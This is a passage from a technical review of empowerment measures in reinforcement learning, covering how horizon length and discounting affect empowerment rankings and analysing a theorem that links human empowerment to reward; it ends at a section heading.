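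How options grow also determines whether a temporary restriction matters in the long run. On an endless square grid, an agent that can step in four directions or stay can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps. If a second agent has to wait ten steps before it can move on the same grid, then at a horizon of 20 steps the two agents can reach 841 and 221 cells, a difference of 1.93 bits. At 1,000 steps, the difference is only 0.03 bits. In a world where options double at every step, the same delay makes a difference of 10 bits at 20 steps, at 1,000 steps and at every longer horizon, because the delayed agent is always ten doublings behind. A longer horizon therefore makes a temporary restriction matter less if options grow as they do on the grid, but not if each option keeps leading to several more.

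### What noise does to a distant horizon

In a noisy world, the effects of early actions can fade. Suppose an agent sets a switch to on or off and then leaves for good. At each later step, the switch flips by accident with probability 1/10. After one such step, the switch carries 0.53 bits about the agent's choice. After five steps it carries 0.08 bits, and after ten it carries 0.008. At long horizons, setting the switch and leaving is almost as bad as never touching it. An agent that stays can set the switch again just before the last possible flip, and so keeps 0.53 bits however long the horizon is.

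Here noise preserves a difference between two situations, because it affects the switch but not whether the agent is beside it. Noise that also erases the agent's starting position removes such differences as the horizon grows. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1/10 chance of being moved to a random cell, whatever it does. Its starting cell can affect where it ends up only if it has not yet been moved, which has probability 0.9ⁿ after n steps. That is 35% after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. At long horizons, any given plan therefore leads to almost the same probabilities from every starting cell, so all cells have almost the same empowerment.

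The common value doesn't have to be zero, because the last few actions can still have an effect. For the robot on the slippery floor, only the last action matters, so its empowerment is 0.189 bits from either room at every horizon.

### Plans fixed in advance

Part of this loss comes from assuming open-loop control, an assumption that matters more for longer plans. Suppose an agent has to pass through k doors and then choose one of two rooms. Each door has two buttons. One opens the door, and the other locks the agent in a cell permanently. The correct button is chosen at random, and a light shows which one it is when the agent arrives.

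An agent under closed-loop control sees the light before it presses a button, so it can reach either room, or the cell by pressing the wrong button. These three outcomes give it 1.58 bits of empowerment for any number of doors. An agent under open-loop control has to guess the buttons, and gets through all k doors with probability 1/2ᵏ. Its choice of room matters only if it gets through, so its empowerment is 1/2ᵏ bits, which is 0.5 bits for one door, 0.03 for five and 0.001 for ten.

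Open-loop empowerment can therefore make a distant prospect look worthless even when a person who observes the state while acting could reach it. Salge and colleagues guess that feedback rarely matters, which may be right for short horizons in orderly worlds but is hard to defend for a person who constantly revises plans that extend over years. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) adopts closed-loop control because the person in its model observes the state while acting. The paper measures influence by James Massey's directed information, which counts only the effect of earlier actions on later events. It also counts the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one and reports the total for the period, so a longer period generally gives a larger number.

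### Sensitivity to control

Research on dynamical systems, which describes motion with equations instead of tables of states, explains why a longer horizon helps in some worlds but not others. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) consider an agent whose actions are too weak to force an outcome. They follow the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, and calculate how much a small push at one moment would change the state at a later one. This effect is the product of the factors by which the system stretches or shrinks the change at each moment in between. Empowerment depends on the sizes of these effects, the noise, and how the agent divides limited effort among its pushes.

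An upright pole is an example of stretching. If the pole is one metre long, a push that gives it a speed of 0.1 radians per second shifts its angle by 0.07 radians after half a second and by 0.36 after one second. If the pole instead hangs down without friction, the same push shifts its angle by 0.03 radians after half a second and has almost no effect on the angle after one second, when the pole is back at the bottom. So the upright position's advantage grows with the horizon, at least until the pole has fallen too far for the approximation to apply.

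Noise can remove most of this advantage. Take two systems with a single number as their state. In the unstable one, any deviation doubles at each step, and in the stable one it halves. An agent can add a push at each step, with a fixed total effort P, and reads the final state with a sensor error of variance w. Random gusts of variance v act in the same way as the pushes. If λ is the factor per step (2 or 1/2), the empowerment is

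$$\mathcal{E}_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{P\,G_n}{w + v\,G_n}\right), \qquad G_n = 1 + \lambda^2 + \lambda^4 + \dots + \lambda^{2(n-1)}$$

With P = 1 and w = 1, the values in bits are:

| Horizon | Unstable, no gusts | Stable, no gusts | Unstable, gusts (v = 1) | Stable, gusts (v = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 5 steps | 4.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
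| 10 steps | 9.21 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Without gusts, the unstable system's empowerment grows by one bit with each step, while the stable system's stops at 0.61 bits. With gusts, both soon stop growing, because instability magnifies the effects of gusts as much as the effects of the agent's actions. A longer horizon favours unstable situations only when little besides the agent disturbs them.

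In the limit of a very long horizon, Tiomkin and colleagues obtain control Lyapunov exponents. An ordinary Lyapunov exponent is the average rate at which small deviations grow over time, and the control version includes only deviations that the agent can cause. The landscape can become flat again in this limit. If almost every path in a system visits the same regions in the same proportions, Oseledets's theorem implies that the ordinary exponents are equal for almost all starting points. The long-run growth rate then doesn't distinguish those starting points, though fixed differences in the total may remain.

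Short horizons can still be enough. Tiomkin and colleagues gave an agent a hanging pendulum and a motor with about a tenth of the torque needed to hold the pole horizontal. At each moment, the agent chose the action that led to the highest empowerment over the next half second. It swung the pole back and forth, brought it upright after about 13 seconds and kept it there, although it received no reward for reaching the upright position. All the published empowerment landscapes for this pendulum use the half-second horizon, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a longer one would have worked better or worse.

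*Unsupervised Real-Time Control through Variational Empowerment* (2017) compared horizons. For a pendulum, five-step empowerment and a sum of one-step empowerments along the agent's path both peaked at the upright position. In a task with a moving ball, ten-step empowerment and the corresponding sum led the ball to very similar places. This is good evidence that the choice of horizon can make little difference in smooth physical systems.

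A multi-step measure does not always agree with a sum of one-step measures. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that presses one of two buttons twice. A display reads 0 until the second press, then reads 1 if the two presses differed and 0 if they matched. The first press has no visible effect, and the second seems to have a random effect to an agent that sees only the display and has forgotten its first press. The one-step measure is therefore zero bits at each step, but the two-step measure is one bit, because the agent can decide in advance what the display will show.

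The method based on small pushes has a further limitation at long horizons, because it measures influence around the path the system follows if the agent does nothing. The further ahead one looks, the less that path resembles anything an active agent would experience. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) removes this restriction by calculating channel capacity around a path that the agent's planned actions can change. Tiomkin and colleagues also ask whether seeking sensitivity could make a system unstable. They don't expect this when the agent has limited power, but they leave the analysis to later work.

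### Counterexamples at every horizon

The other two worlds in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* contain two states with the same empowerment at every horizon, although one state gives the agent more control over its path. No choice of n can separate them, because n-step empowerment depends only on where the agent ends up.

A small example has the same structure. In the first world, a student spends a year in Paris or Rome. Paris leads to a permanent job as a teacher, and Rome to a permanent job as a nurse. In the second world, both jobs remain open after either city. In both worlds the student can reach two cities after one step and two jobs after two or more, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But a student who wants to live in Paris and become a nurse can do both only in the second world. The paper makes the same point with rewards. If one early state and one late state each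 carry a reward, the agent can pursue the two independently in only one of the paper's worlds.

One fix is to include the past in the state. If the final state records where the student lived, the second world has four outcomes and the first still has two. People remember their past, so this is a natural way to describe a person. However, a complete record of past actions gives every state the same empowerment.

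Another fix is to count paths. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that including the intermediate states can never lower the information, since they make it easier to infer the agent's actions. In a deterministic world, the whole-path measure is the logarithm of the number of different paths. In the five-cell corridor, it behaves very differently from the count of final cells.

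| Horizon | Final cells, centre / end | Gap | Paths, centre / end | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 / 2 | 0.58 bits | 3 / 2 | 0.58 bits |
| 2 steps | 5 / 3 | 0.74 bits | 9 / 5 | 0.85 bits |
| 3 steps | 5 / 4 | 0.32 bits | 25 / 13 | 0.94 bits |
| 4 steps | 5 / 5 | 0 bits | 69 / 35 | 0.98 bits |

When we count paths, the centre keeps its lead at every horizon, and the gap approaches 1 bit. The hub of the star also does better by this measure. Over one to four steps, it scores 2, 2, 4 and 4 bits, while a point scores 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the hub is never behind.

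Counting paths does not remove the reversal between A and B. Four paths lead from A to its dead ends and 2ⁿ paths lead from B, so the figures are the same as before and A still scores higher at one step. The new measure also rewards aimless movement. In the corridor, each additional step eventually adds about 1.45 bits, because the agent can pace up and down in more ways. Over a thousand steps, the agent has about 1,450 bits of influence over its path, although it can end up in only five places.

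## Does discounting solve the horizon problem?

Discounting replaces the single horizon n with a range of horizons and gives longer ones less weight. Schneider and colleagues sum the n-step empowerments for many values of n, with smaller weights for larger n. Ji and colleagues measure influence on the state at a random time that is more likely to be early than late. Both methods fix some of the failures described in the previous section, but someone must still choose the discount.

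### A weighted sum of horizons

Schneider and colleagues define discounted empowerment as

$$\mathcal{E}_\lambda(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda^{n-1}\, \mathcal{E}_n(s)$$

Here λ is the inner discount, with 0 < λ ≤ 1, and N is the longest horizon, which the paper sets to the length of an episode (one attempt at the task). The paper proposes the sum so that a designer doesn't have to search for the value of n that suits a particular environment.

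In the corridor of five cells, the sum does what they hope. The centre leads the end at one, two and three steps and is level with it after that, so its lead in discounted empowerment is

$$0.585 + 0.737\lambda + 0.322\lambda^2 \text{ bits,}$$

which is positive for every λ. The centre also leads cells 2 and 4, by 0.322λ bits. With a fixed horizon, the centre was the only best cell at exactly two steps. With the sum, it is the only best cell at every discount, because the long horizons add the same amount to every cell and leave the order to the short ones.

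The sum also ranks the hub of the star above the points, even though which of them had higher empowerment alternated with the horizon. With no limit on N, the hub's sum is higher by 2 − 2λ + 2λ² − …, or 2/(1 + λ) bits. The sum doesn't help with the student who chooses between Paris and Rome, because the two versions of that world have the same empowerment at every horizon, so any weighted sum of those values is also the same.

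Although the centre of the corridor keeps its lead, the lead becomes a small part of the total as λ rises. With 32 horizons, the figures are:

| λ | Centre's lead over the end | Centre's total | Lead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 bits | 3.9 bits | 26% |
| 0.95 | 1.58 bits | 36.7 bits | 4% |
| 1 | 1.64 bits | 73.6 bits | 2% |

An agent that knows these values exactly still walks to the centre. The share matters when a program only estimates the values, because an error of a few per cent can hide the centre's lead. It also matters if a designer rescales the total and adds it to another reward.

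### From an arbitrary horizon to an arbitrary discount

The states A and B from the last section are a harder test, because the order itself changes with the horizon. A always scores 2 bits and B scores n bits at horizon n. Over four horizons, A's lead is

$$1 + 0\cdot\lambda - \lambda^2 - 2\lambda^3$$

which is positive until λ reaches about 0.66. An agent with λ = 0.6 goes to A and gives up everything that lies beyond B, while an agent with λ = 0.7 goes to B. The longest horizon matters as well. The switch comes at 0.57 if N is five, and at 0.5 if N has no limit. If N is three, B never wins, although it draws level at λ = 1. A designer who used to choose n now chooses λ and N.

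A high discount factor doesn't remove the problem. With λ = 0.95 and 32 horizons, the weighted average horizon is about 12 steps, so B scores about 12 bits. If A led to 8,192 dead ends instead of four, it would score 13 bits at every horizon and rank above B, even though B leads to over four billion possible states after 32 steps. For any λ below 1, there is a similar pair of states whose ranking would reverse if λ were slightly higher.

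The sum is still an improvement over a fixed horizon. To an agent with n = 4, two states that differ only at step three look identical. The sum reflects a difference at any horizon, for every λ, unless an opposite difference at another horizon cancels it.

### The pre-training experiments

Schneider and colleagues tested discounted empowerment in the gridworld from the last section, where agents first learn to seek empowerment and then to reach a goal cell. They used λ = 0.95 and episodes of 32 steps, and each stage lasted 16 million steps. For the simpler learning algorithms, training for every possible goal took 835 runs per algorithm, which corresponds to 167 goal cells with five random seeds each. REINFORCE agents pre-trained on discounted empowerment learned their tasks more efficiently than those pre-trained on a fixed horizon, and they didn't require tuning n. Schneider and colleagues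 conclude that the discounted version is the most effective choice for pre-training.

The benefit of pre-training depended on the learning algorithm. It was largest for REINFORCE and for actor-critic learning, which also estimates how good each state is. Schneider and colleagues also tried two more advanced algorithms, PPO and DQN, which received the grid as an image and had to reach randomly chosen goals. PPO showed no clear improvement, but DQN learned faster with pre-training and ended with somewhat better performance. The researchers suspect that pre-training steadies learning, which the more advanced algorithms already do by other means.

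They also report that performance was "largely insensitive" to λ. This is the most important claim for the horizon problem, but the evidence for it is thin because the paper doesn't compare different values of λ. The claim is plausible for a grid of this kind because, as in the corridor, short horizons tend to favour the same central cells, so changing their relative weights hardly alters the ranking of cells. A world with choices like A and B would be a better test, because different horizons favour different choices there.

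Two other details limit the result. The experiments used plain five-step empowerment in a noisy version of the grid, where the agent slipped sideways 20% of the time, so they don't show how the discounted version copes with noise. Some agents also learned in pre-training to imitate the action probabilities that achieve the channel capacity in each cell, which doesn't lead them to seek out cells with high empowerment. These agents learned faster than agents that started from scratch, but more slowly than agents that did seek out such cells. Some of the benefit of pre-training may therefore come from starting with varied behaviour rather than from finding cells with high empowerment.

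### Influence at a random time

In the version by Ji and colleagues, the agent picks a skill and follows it until a random stopping time. Empowerment is the most information that the state at that time can give about which skill the agent picked. The stopping time follows the formula given earlier for K, except that the count starts at 0, so the agent may stop before its first move. The average stopping time is one step shorter than the average K, which makes it 1 step for a discount of 0.5 and 19 steps for 0.95.

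An agent that starts at A is still there at the stopping time with probability 1 − γ_in, in which case its location gives no information about its skill. Otherwise it is in one of the four dead ends, and its location gives 2 bits. The empowerment of A is therefore 2γ_in bits. Ji and colleagues prove the general result, which is γ_in log₂ K for K dead ends. At B, the state at step t identifies t binary choices, so the empowerment in bits equals the average stopping time, γ_in/(1 − γ_in). At a discount of 0.5, both states have an empowerment of 1 bit. At 0.95, A has 1.9 bits and B has 19.

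The switch comes at 0.5, as it did for the weighted sum with unlimited N. A planner can get the same result with the outer discount alone. If it adds discounted one-step empowerments along the agent's path, A contributes 2 bits once and then nothing, while B and its successors contribute 1 bit at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ_out), so B wins when γ_out exceeds 0.5. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) points out that the rule for combining the empowerment of successive states is a separate choice from the definition of empowerment. In this example, the discount's value determines where the agent goes, wherever the designer applies it.

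The random-time version differs from a weighted average of n-step empowerments because an observer of the state doesn't know when the clock stopped. Suppose an agent is in the left of two cells and can stay or move to the other. Its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon of one step or more. With γ_in = 0.5, the clock stops before the first move half the time, so the weighted average is 0.5 bits. Under random timing, an agent found in the left cell may have meant to stay or may not have had time to leave, and this ambiguity lowers its empowerment to 0.32 bits. In a deterministic world, the random-time value never exceeds the weighted average with the same weights, because learning the stopping time can only help the observer.

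### Empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues prove a theorem that gives the random-time version a geometric meaning. Each skill produces an occupancy, a list of the probabilities that the agent is in each state when the clock stops. In the two-cell world with γ_in = 0.5, an agent that stays has the occupancy (1, 0), and an agent that moves at once and then stays has (0.5, 0.5). All other behaviour gives an occupancy between these two.

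The theorem measures the distance between occupancies by the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is zero when p and q are equal and grows as outcomes that are common under p become rare under q. If 𝒫(s) is the set of occupancies that the agent can produce from s, then

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \min_q \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s)} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The central occupancy q is the one whose distance to the furthest reachable occupancy is smallest. That distance is the radius of the set of reachable occupancies, and it equals the potential empowerment of s. In the two-cell world, the centre is (0.8, 0.2). The divergence between it and each of the two extremes is 0.32 bits, the empowerment found above.

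The proof bounds empowerment above and below by the radius. For any set of skills and any q, the average divergence of the skills' occupancies from q equals the mutual information plus the divergence of their overall mixture from q. The mutual information therefore can't exceed the largest divergence from q, so empowerment is at most the radius. For the lower bound, q is the mixture produced by the best possible skills and probabilities, whose mutual information is the empowerment. If some reachable occupancy were further from q than the empowerment, the agent could gain information by giving that occupancy a little probability. No gain is possible at the optimum, so the radius is at most the empowerment.

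The theorem also applies to noisy worlds, where counting reachable states fails. It makes precise the old observation that empowered states are central. They are central among the occupancies an agent can produce, but not necessarily on a map. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which a key gives access to extra areas. With both discounts at 0.99, the agent first went to the end of a hallway to fetch the key, then to the middle of the grid.

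They also prove that empowerment equals an average saving in search time. Suppose someone repeatedly restarts the agent at A and waits for it to stop in a particular dead end. This takes four times as many attempts on average if the agent picks its skill at random each time as it does if the agent always uses the right skill. A factor of four is 2 bits, and multiplying by the probability γ_in that the agent has left A gives 2γ_in bits again.

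This helps explain why doorways can have high empowerment. From a doorway, an agent that commits to going left or right soon reaches places that an undecided agent would reach much less often. Ji and colleagues mapped empowerment in eight-by-eight grids with a wall and an opening. At a discount of 0.5, empowerment was highest at the door in one grid but in the middle of each half in another. At 0.95, the high values were around the door in both. Here too, the discount decides where the agent goes. In the second grid, raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 would move the agent from inside a room to the doorway.

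### Why the landscape flattens again

As the inner discount approaches 1, the differences between states disappear if the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose a deterministic world has N states, and the agent can walk from s to s′ in d steps. At s, it can plan to walk to s′ first and then use any skill available there. The clock is still running when it arrives with probability γ_in^d. If so, the remaining time has the same distribution as a fresh stopping time, because the chance of stopping is the same at every step.

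If an observer knew whether the walk was over, this plan would carry γ_in^d ℰ(s′) bits on average. Not knowing costs the observer at most h(γ_in^d), the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. Therefore

$$\mathcal{E}(s) \ge \gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,d}\,\mathcal{E}(s') - h(\gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,d})$$

If the agent can also get back from s′ to s within d steps, the same argument works in reverse. Since empowerment can't exceed log₂ N,

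$$|\mathcal{E}(s)-\mathcal{E}(s')| \le (1-\gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,d})\log_2 N + h(\gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,d})$$

Both terms on the right go to zero as γ_in approaches 1. In the five-cell corridor, where d is at most 4, two cells can differ by at most 0.33 bits at a discount of 0.99 and at most 0.05 bits at 0.999.

The weighted sum behaves similarly. The centre's lead over the end never exceeds 1.64 bits, so if the sum is divided by the total weight to give an average per horizon, the lead becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. Discounting therefore makes the differences between states fade gradually, whereas a long fixed horizon removes them abruptly. As before, differences can survive if some moves are irreversible. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves a similar bound for its rival measure, POWER. If two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at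 most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards, which also shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

### The fading influence of one action

In the argument above, the agent chooses a whole way of behaving. To save computation, a designer could instead measure the influence of only the next action and treat the agent's later actions as part of the world. A high discount can then do more harm, because it removes the influence itself as well as the differences between states.

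Take the world from the last section in which, at every step, the agent has a 1/10 chance of being moved to a random cell. If the agent has two actions, its first action can carry at most 0.9ᵏ bits to the state k steps later. Averaging over a random time that starts at one step gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma_{\text{in}})\,\gamma_{\text{in}}^{\,k-1}\,0.9^k = \frac{0.9\,(1-\gamma_{\text{in}})}{1-0.9\,\gamma_{\text{in}}}$$

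| Inner discount | Average time | Most that one action can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.82 bits |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 0.31 bits |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.08 bits |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 0.009 bits |

If empowerment is measured one action at a time, an agent with steady control over its surroundings can look almost powerless at long horizons. Measuring it over a complete skill avoids this because the agent's last few actions before the horizon ends still have an effect.

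Even in a world without noise, the agent's own habits can erase the effect of an action. Someone who can choose between two cafés for lunch but always goes home in the evening has 1 bit of influence over where they are at one o'clock and none over where they are at midnight. Some influence may last longer if the state description includes what they ate or whom they met.

### A discount per step needs a clock

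A discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps, so the time it covers depends on the length of a step. The horizon is only a few typed words if each step is a keystroke, but nearly three weeks if each step is a day.

To keep the same outlook when the step length changes from Δt to Δt′, a designer has to change the discount from γ to

$$\gamma' = \gamma^{\,\Delta t'/\Delta t}$$

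so that an event ten seconds away has the same weight before and after. For example, a robot that acts once per second with a discount of 0.95 looks about 20 seconds ahead. If an engineer speeds up its controller to ten actions per second and leaves the discount at 0.95, it looks only 2 seconds ahead. The right value is now 0.95^0.1, or about 0.995. In the weighted sum, the engineer would also have to multiply the longest horizon by ten.

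The correction preserves the weights, but empowerment may still change. A robot that can change course ten times a second has more possible plans than one that can do so once a second, and it may be able to reach more states. Salge and colleagues say that the length of a time step is closely related to the horizon. In their method for continuous worlds, which treats the effects of actions as approximately linear, longer steps let the agent look further ahead but make the approximation worse. A designer who copies a published discount therefore also needs to copy the length of the time step.

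### Soft horizons and limited repertoires

Other researchers tried to reduce the horizon problem before discounting became common. *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv) begins with impoverished empowerment, which limits how many action sequences an agent may keep. The algorithm groups sequences that lead to similar outcomes and keeps one from each group. In a grid with walls, it reduced 4,096 six-move sequences to four, which often included one that went through a doorway.

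However, keeping fewer sequences doesn't make a long horizon more informative. In a deterministic world, an agent limited to four sequences scores 2 bits in every state from which it can reach at least four others. Impoverished empowerment therefore varies less between states than the original, which makes it less useful for comparing them. It is useful for choosing a small, varied set of plans.

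Soft-horizon empowerment adds a second stage. The program considers every sequence of n actions and then everything the agent could do in a further m steps. It groups the n-step sequences whose possible futures overlap, so that each group represents a strategy. From each group, it picks the sequence that contributes most to empowerment over all n + m steps. The agent thus takes into account which of the states it could reach in n steps are dead ends.

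Anthony and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of Pac-Man, where three ghosts chase the player through a maze and success is measured only by how long the player survives. They ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for each combination of n and m. With m = 0, increasing n from one to four made no difference, because a position in which the player was dead counted as much as any other. With m = 1, the player survived longer, and each further increase in m extended survival again. The player fled from the ghosts although its instructions did not include survival.

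The result shows that looking beyond the end of a plan helps, but it is less clear that a soft horizon is better than ordinary empowerment. An ordinary empowerment agent already looks beyond its next move, because it compares the empowerment of the states it could move to. The version with m = 0 leaves out that comparison, so it is a weak baseline.

The method also requires setting two horizons instead of one, and a puzzle in the same paper shows that the choice matters. A box blocks a doorway, and the player has four moves and no goal. The program may keep two of the 256 possible sequences. With m = 3, about 95% of the selected sequences pushed the box aside or through the door. With m = 5, 93% left the player next to the untouched box. From there it could reach 38 different states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 (4.95 bits) if it cleared the door at once. Looking two steps further ahead made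 the player postpone clearing the door, the move most people would make, because waiting kept more options open.

### Counting whole paths

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* suggests counting whole trajectories under stationary policies, which is an attractive way to fix the horizon problem. A deterministic world with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many such policies, and therefore finitely many trajectories, even if they go on forever. The measure then needs neither a horizon nor a discount.

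It also distinguishes the two versions of the student's choice, giving 2 bits if both jobs stay open whichever city the student picks and 1 bit if the city determines the job.

In the corridor, however, empowerment again becomes the same in every cell. An agent with one fixed action per cell can stay where it is forever, or it can walk to another cell and either stop there or turn back. If it turns back, its policy for the previous cell sends it forward again, so it moves between those two cells forever. Each of the other four cells therefore adds two trajectories, for a total of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 from every starting cell, or 3.17 bits. The centre has higher empowerment than the end at two steps, but the difference is gone after five.

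*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* lets the agent's choices depend on its history. This restores the difference but brings back the horizon problem, because the total then grows with the length of the period. In the corridor, the centre's lead of about 1 bit becomes a smaller share of the total as the period gets longer.

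## Does more empowerment let a person get more of what they want?

Raising a person's empowerment helps them only if they can then get more of what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a theorem linking the influence of a person's actions to that person's reward, and Ji and colleagues give one linking empowerment to the reward from picking the best of several skills. Both theorems set a lower bound on reward, but neither shows that a state with more empowerment gives more reward than a state with less. The first theorem's proof also has serious gaps.

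### A guarantee for a single step

The simplest guarantee covers one decision with N possible outcomes. Suppose the person's goal is one of these outcomes, drawn at random, and the person always takes the action most likely to achieve it. If their one-step empowerment is ℰ bits, then

$$\text{average chance of success} \;\ge\; \frac{2^{\mathcal{E}}}{N}$$

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, prove an equivalent inequality. On the slippery floor with two rooms, where empowerment is 0.189 bits, the inequality guarantees a success rate of at least 57%, while the actual rate is 75%.

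The proof follows from the radius theorem in the last section. Let m(s) be the best chance of reaching outcome s with any action, and let Z be the sum of these chances over all outcomes. Take q(s) = m(s)/Z as the centre. The divergence of any action's outcomes from this centre is

$$\sum_s p(s\mid a)\log_2\frac{p(s\mid a)\,Z}{m(s)} \;\le\; \log_2 Z$$

because p(s|a) is never larger than m(s). Empowerment is therefore at most log₂ Z, and Z/N is the average chance of success. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses the same centre in its proof, and conjectures that similar inequalities hold for decisions with many steps.

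The guarantee depends on the person choosing well. Someone who presses one of two buttons at random gets the room they want half the time. Their potential empowerment is still 1 bit, which according to the formula should mean they succeed every time. Heitzig and Potham point out that the inequality fails in this way for people with limited rationality.

### The long-horizon theorem

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* allows for people who make mistakes, and covers many steps. It measures effective empowerment, using one discount γ for both purposes:

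$$\mathcal{E}_\gamma = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(A_t; S^+ \mid \text{history up to } t)\Big]$$

Here Aₜ is the person's action at time t, and S⁺ is the state at a random later time, which is further off on average when γ is closer to 1. The theorem holds that for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J_\gamma$$

where J is the person's total discounted reward, averaged over the goals they might have, e is about 2.718, and information is in nats. The number β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its value), so if one action is worth 1 and another 0, a person with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time, and a person with β = 5 does so 99% of the time.

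The theorem assumes that the person's reward function is equally likely to be any division of a fixed total among the states, so no state is favoured in advance. It also assumes that every state has some chance of occurring and that the person is noisily rational in the way just described. The rewards are scaled by 1 − γ, which keeps the total reward over time between 0 and 1 however long the horizon.

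Rearranged, the inequality gives a minimum reward of (e/β)√ℰ. With an effective empowerment of 0.01 nats, the minimum is 0.27 for a person with β = 1 and 0.027 for a person with β = 10. So the guarantee is weaker for the more reliable person, who would normally get more from the same options.

### How the proof goes

The proof links empowerment to reward through the person's goal, in three steps.

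1. The sum over time contains one term for each action. By the chain rule for mutual information, the proof replaces this sum with the information that a whole sequence of actions carries about a single later state.
2. As γ approaches 1, the later state moves so far into the future that, for fixed behaviour by the person and the assistant, its probabilities no longer depend on the present state or action. They still depend on the person's goal, because the goal determines how the person behaves. Once we know the goal, the actions therefore tell us nothing more about the far-off state. By the data processing inequality, the actions can't carry more information about that state than they carry about the goal.
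3. Actions reveal a goal only if the person's choices differ from random ones. A lemma shows that when the values of k actions lie between 0 and 1, the entropy of a noisily rational choice is at least ln k − (β/e)². The proof uses this lemma to bound the information about the goal by the square of βJ/e.

Taking the square root gives the theorem. The lemma in the third step is correct. The variance of a quantity between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, which gives a slightly stronger version, with β²/8 in place of β²/e².

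### Control, or only a clue to the goal?

The criticisms of this proof, here and in the next subsection, are an independent analysis and not findings of the paper.

The second step removes the causal influence that empowerment was meant to measure. Suppose a person goes to one of two cafés every day and can choose freely each time. Half of all people firmly prefer the left café and half the right. An observer who doesn't know this person's preference learns it from today's visit, and can then predict which café the person will go to a year from now. Today's action carries 1 bit of information about that future state but doesn't cause it, since the person will choose again on the day.

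If the observer already knows the preference, today's action carries zero bits of information about it, although the person has as much control as before. The theorem's measure conditions on the full history, so even if the observer starts out not knowing the preference, only the first visit counts. Someone who picks a café on a whim each day scores zero from the start, although they can go to either café whenever they like.

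In this limit, the quantity therefore measures how much an action reveals about the person's goal. An assistant could increase it by making the person's early choices reveal more about that goal. This might be useful to an assistant that planned to act on what it learned, but the proposal was to avoid inferring goals.

At shorter horizons, the present action does affect the later state, and the measure includes real control. The theorem doesn't apply there because its proof needs γ to approach 1. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) builds on the same objective with γ = 0, so the theorem doesn't support its method.

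### Checking the other steps

The first step misapplies the chain rule. The rule divides the information about one later state among successive actions, but the objective uses a new later state after every action. Suppose a person moves to either of two rooms with equal probability at each step, and γ is 0.9. The objective adds up to 0.072 bits, but the whole sequence of actions carries only 0.039 bits about a single later state, so the sum exceeds its supposed upper limit. The ratio stays close to two as γ approaches 1.

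The third step of the proof understates the maximum entropy of a sequence of actions. It uses ln(K|𝒜|), where |𝒜| is the number of available actions and K + 1 is the length of the sequence. But there are |𝒜|^(K + 1) possible sequences, so the maximum is (K + 1) ln|𝒜|. For example, ten choices between two actions allow 1,024 sequences, which gives a maximum of 10 bits, while the proof's formula gives 4.2. Applying the lemma to each action separately avoids this error, but the upper limit then rises by (β/e)² with every action in the sequence.

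The proof also multiplies (β/e)² by the square of the reward, which is at most 1, and so gives a smaller upper limit than the lemma justifies. For example, suppose a person with β = 1 wants to reach one of two rooms, each equally likely to be the goal, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. They choose correctly 73.1% of the time, so their average reward is 0.731. Their action carries 0.111 nats of information about the goal, which is within the lemma's limit of 0.135 but above the proof's limit of (0.731/e)², or 0.072.

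Even if these steps were repaired, another problem would remain. Because the rewards are scaled by 1 − γ, a single action matters less as the horizon grows, provided its effects fade. A person with a fixed β then becomes nearly indifferent between actions. In the two-room world, a person with β = 10 for whom all the reward lies in the left room goes left 71% of the time when γ is 0.9, 52% when it is 0.99, and 50.2% when it is 0.999.

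With γ = 0.999, the square root of the effective empowerment in this world is about 0.022, so the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least about 0.006. Someone who chose rooms by tossing a coin would get 0.5. The inequality holds here only because empowerment shrinks toward zero while the reward stays at the level of chance.

The paper also describes the reward prior as having a mean of zero, which doesn't fit the range of 0 to 1 used in the proof. If we subtract the chance level to make the mean zero, the average reward is 0.0008, below the guaranteed 0.006, so the inequality is false. Moving γ closer to 1 widens the gap. The theorem would need the person's β to rise roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ) as the horizon lengthens, so that their behaviour doesn't become random.

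None of this shows that empowering people fails to help them. It means that this theorem is not good evidence that it does.

### Choosing the best of several skills

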